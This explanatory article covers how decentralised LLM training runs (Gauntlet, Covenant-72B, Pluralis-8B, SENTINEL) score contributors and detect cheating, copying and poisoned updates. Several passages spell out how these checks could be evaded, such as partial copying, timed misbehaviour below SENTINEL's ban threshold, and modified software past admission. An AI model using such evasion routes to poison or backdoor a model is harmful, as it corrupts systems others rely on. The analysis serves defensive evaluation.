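Failing any of these checks multiplies part of a client's score, $\mu$, by 0.75. Five failures in a row leave $\mu$ at 24% of its original value, and ten leave it at about 6%. The penalty works only while $\mu$ is positive, since multiplying a negative value by 0.75 raises it toward zero.

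### Measuring what an update is worth

The validator then tests a few clients more thoroughly. It measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on random text, applies one client's update $\Delta$ and measures the loss again:

$$\text{loss score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta).$$

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate because a single client's update is noisier than an averaged update, and a large step could make an honest update look harmful.

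Unlike a leave-one-out score, this score doesn't fall to zero when another client sends a similar update. Two clients that did equivalent work both score well, but so does a client that copied one of them. Gauntlet therefore assigns each client its own text in every round and compares how much the update lowers the loss on that text and on random text. The result goes into a running average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{sign}(\text{score on assigned text} - \text{score on random text}).$$

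An honest client should usually do better on the text it trained on. If it does so in 80% of tests, its $\mu$ averages 0.6. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so the copier should pass only about half its tests and have a $\mu$ near 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the copier's $\mu$ would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

The validator could test only five clients per round. With 25 clients, it would test each one about once every five rounds. If an honest client began copying, its $\mu$ would take about seven tests, or 35 rounds, to fall by half. The formula also does not include the size of the difference between the two scores, so a client might pass by copying most of an update and training briefly on its own text. Lidin and colleagues did not test this.

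Loss scores vary a lot from one round to the next, but the order of the clients within a round is steadier. The validator therefore ranks the five clients by their scores on random text and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The final score is the client's rating multiplied by $\mu$. Only the 15 clients with the highest scores contribute to the next update, with equal weight.

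Each client's payment is proportional to the square of its lead over the lowest score, which is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware between several accounts. If someone with ten processors could run one client with a lead of 10 or ten clients with leads of 1, the single client would earn ten times as much as the ten combined. But if combining the processors raised the lead only to 2, the single client would earn $2^2 = 4$ units, while the ten clients would earn 10 in total.

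Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in a small simulation with three clients. The client that trained on twice as much text rose above the ordinary client in the ratings, and the client whose model was three rounds behind soon fell below it. The sync check could have missed the client that was behind, since a gap of three rounds gives a score of at most 3. None of the simulated clients copied updates or tried to poison the model.

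### Why Gauntlet rescales instead of raising an alarm

A client's rating falls only after the validator has tested that client, and a single very large update could ruin the model before then. Gauntlet prevents this by dividing every update by its norm before averaging, so all updates have norm 1. This requires no threshold and no judgement about whether a large update came from an attacker or a software fault.

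By the influence bound for clipped updates, one hostile client among 15 can then move the average by at most 1/15, but the sign step that follows can magnify a small shift. For example, if the honest clients' values for a parameter sum to +0.01 and the attacker contributes −0.02, the parameter moves a full step in the wrong direction.

Lidin and colleagues assume that all clients train on similar text, so the norms of honest clients' updates should not differ much, and rescaling updates to equal norms suits this run. They report, without giving figures, that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of bad updates and, in simulations where every client cooperated, did not slow training.

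Among hospitals, the same rule could do real harm by removing all of an honest minority's influence on the final value. In the earlier example, 90 hospitals favour a value of 0 and ten favour 10. If every update were rescaled to length 1, the 90 would always outweigh the ten and the model would settle around 0, whereas clipping at 1 let it reach 0.11.

Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which clipping would leave unchanged. A hospital whose data the model already fits may send a short update that is mostly noise. Rescaling makes it as long as an update from a hospital whose data the model fits poorly. Like clipping, rescaling hides unusual norms unless the coordinator records them first.

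### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that used Gauntlet. It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as many tokens.

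This run scaled updates relative to the median norm instead of setting every norm to 1. Lidin and colleagues don't give the exact formula, but if five updates have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20, rescaling them all to the median would shorten the last one to 1.1. The length of the updates affected how far the model moved because this run applied the average update itself and not just its sign.

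Each round had 20 minutes of training, followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were training about 94.5% of the time. Because the operators fixed the length of the training window, an unusual delay could appear only in the communication phase. The threshold for an unusual delay also depends on the system. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run open only to approved clients, took about 8.3 minutes to communicate after each training period.

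On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round, so the difference of 7.5 clients is not a count of cheating clients. The operators kept more clients active than they needed so that others could quickly replace any that dropped out.

The cap alone must have excluded at least 4.4 clients per round on average, so at most 3.1 exclusions per round need another explanation, such as a failed check, a poor update or suspected copying. Lidin and colleagues don't break the exclusions down by cause. The cap may also have excluded some cheating clients, and others may have been among the 16.9 clients whose updates counted.

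At least 70 different accounts contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because accounts can change owners. But one person can hold several accounts, so the true number could be lower. A change of owner also makes an account's history less useful, since the new owner could inherit a good record.

The operators also used participation records to adjust the training schedule. Fewer clients joined than planned, so they kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run to allow more time to reach the target amount of text.

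### Pluralis-8B

A later open run depended more on controlling who could join. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, between 14 May and 23 June 2026, and described the run in their paper *Agora*. They split the model into seven consecutive stages, so each client held only one part. Several computers ran each stage and regularly averaged a small share of their parameters. Outsiders ran 330 computers over the run, with about 60 connected at a time. The paper describes a public ranking of contributors but no payments.

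An admission server checked each computer's hardware, connection and identity, and whether it was running unmodified software. It received 3.33 million requests to join and refused 99.98% of them:

| Reason for refusal | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The run was full | 89.0% |
| The request was malformed | 10.5% |
| Other causes, including outdated or modified software, blocked connections and invalid credentials | Under 0.5% |

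The last row covers up to about 16,700 requests, but it too provides little evidence about cheating. The requests came from only 612 internet addresses, some of which sent thousands, and the paper doesn't count modified software separately.

The run relied heavily on the software check. Outsiders ran about 12 of the 16 computers in each of the five middle stages, and each computer clipped its own gradients and reported how many examples it had processed. The averaging rule weighted computers by those counts and did not limit the size of the parameters they sent. Someone who got modified software past the check could therefore have sent harmful parameters and claimed extra weight. Avraham and colleagues reduced the risk by running the first and last stages themselves and letting only their own computers calculate the averages.

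Most of the recorded problems were faults and departures. Outside computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. Those joining usually had an outdated copy of the model, so for 500 steps they received the averaged parameters without contributing their own. Avraham and colleagues found no significant jumps in loss or gradient norm when these computers began contributing. Around step 40,000, many outside computers left at once and the loss was disturbed, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

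Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused computers to fail while training a model with about one billion parameters. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected computers completed each average, and it recovered once the faulty ones were gone. They then had each computer shut itself down if it failed to complete two of its last three averaging rounds.

A single gradient-norm limit may not suit a whole model. The last stage consistently had larger norms than the others, so its clipping limit was 0.756, twice the 0.378 used for the other stages. A single alarm threshold for all stages would have flagged the last stage too often or missed unusual norms in the others.

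The three runs used the signals in different ways:

| Signal | Gauntlet's first run | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Rescaled to 1 | Scaled relative to the median | Recorded, then clipped on each computer |
| Contribution value | Change in loss | Change in loss | Amount of work done, not its effect on the loss |
| Participation | Best 15 clients count | Up to 20 clients count | About 60 outside computers at a time |
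| Timing | Fixed submission window | Fixed training window | Removal after two failed averages in three |

### Reports of cheating

Guides and newsletters about Bittensor describe several kinds of cheating but not how common they are. Learn Bittensor, a guide for participants, describes "bucket copying", in which clients copy other clients' updates from cloud storage. According to the guide, validators check whether clients worked on their assigned text and penalise copiers heavily.

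Validators can cheat as well, by copying one another's scores instead of testing clients. TAO Times' *Cheaters Begone!* reports that the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, responded by encrypting validators' scores until a later date, so that validators could copy only old scores.

TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* describes the rewards on the part of Bittensor that hosted Covenant-72B. The operators withheld half of the clients' rewards during the run and 95% afterwards, with the remaining 5% going to the winner of a contest. They withhold everything if they detect gaming. The stated reason for the 95% figure is that clients have no model to train between runs, so it is not evidence of cheating.

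The best-documented failure was a dispute between organisations. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, left Bittensor in April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The company accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its rewards. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's token fell by 15% after Covenant AI announced its exit. In a paid run, participation may therefore drop suddenly only because the work has become less profitable.

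### Why live runs cannot give a detection rate

Nobody knows how many cheats are present in a live run, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. If a validator correctly rejects three copied updates in a round, its log looks the same whether it caught every copy or only three of 12. The false alarm rate is just as hard to establish, because nobody knows how many of the rejected clients were honest.

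A good final model doesn't settle the question either, because free riders and backdoors may barely change its test scores. Gauntlet's effect on the result is also unknown without a second run that has the same clients but doesn't use Gauntlet.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured detection by planting attackers in the training of models split into stages, as in Pluralis-8B. Trusted computers between the stages keep a running average of the signals that pass through and flag any client whose signals differ too much from it. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the method generally reached F1 scores above 0.9. It caught the most damaging attacks most reliably and sometimes missed weaker ones. All the attacks aimed to disrupt training, so the results don't show whether the method would catch a backdoor.

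SENTINEL bans a client after five mild violations and cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. An attacker that misbehaved once every 101 steps would therefore never reach five. The rule can also ban honest clients. If 1% of an honest client's steps triggered a false alarm at random, the client would collect a violation every 100 steps on average but lose one only about every 173, so SENTINEL would eventually ban it. At 0.5%, the client would collect one every 200 steps and lose one about every 130, so a ban would be much less likely.

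An operator could measure how often the validator catches cheating in a live run by secretly submitting cheating updates of its own. If it submitted 100 copied updates from test accounts and the validator caught 90, the detection rate for that kind of copying would be about 90%, give or take six percentage points. The operator would have to keep the test updates out of the model and repeat the test for each kind of cheating. These tests would not measure detection of methods that the operator had not thought of.
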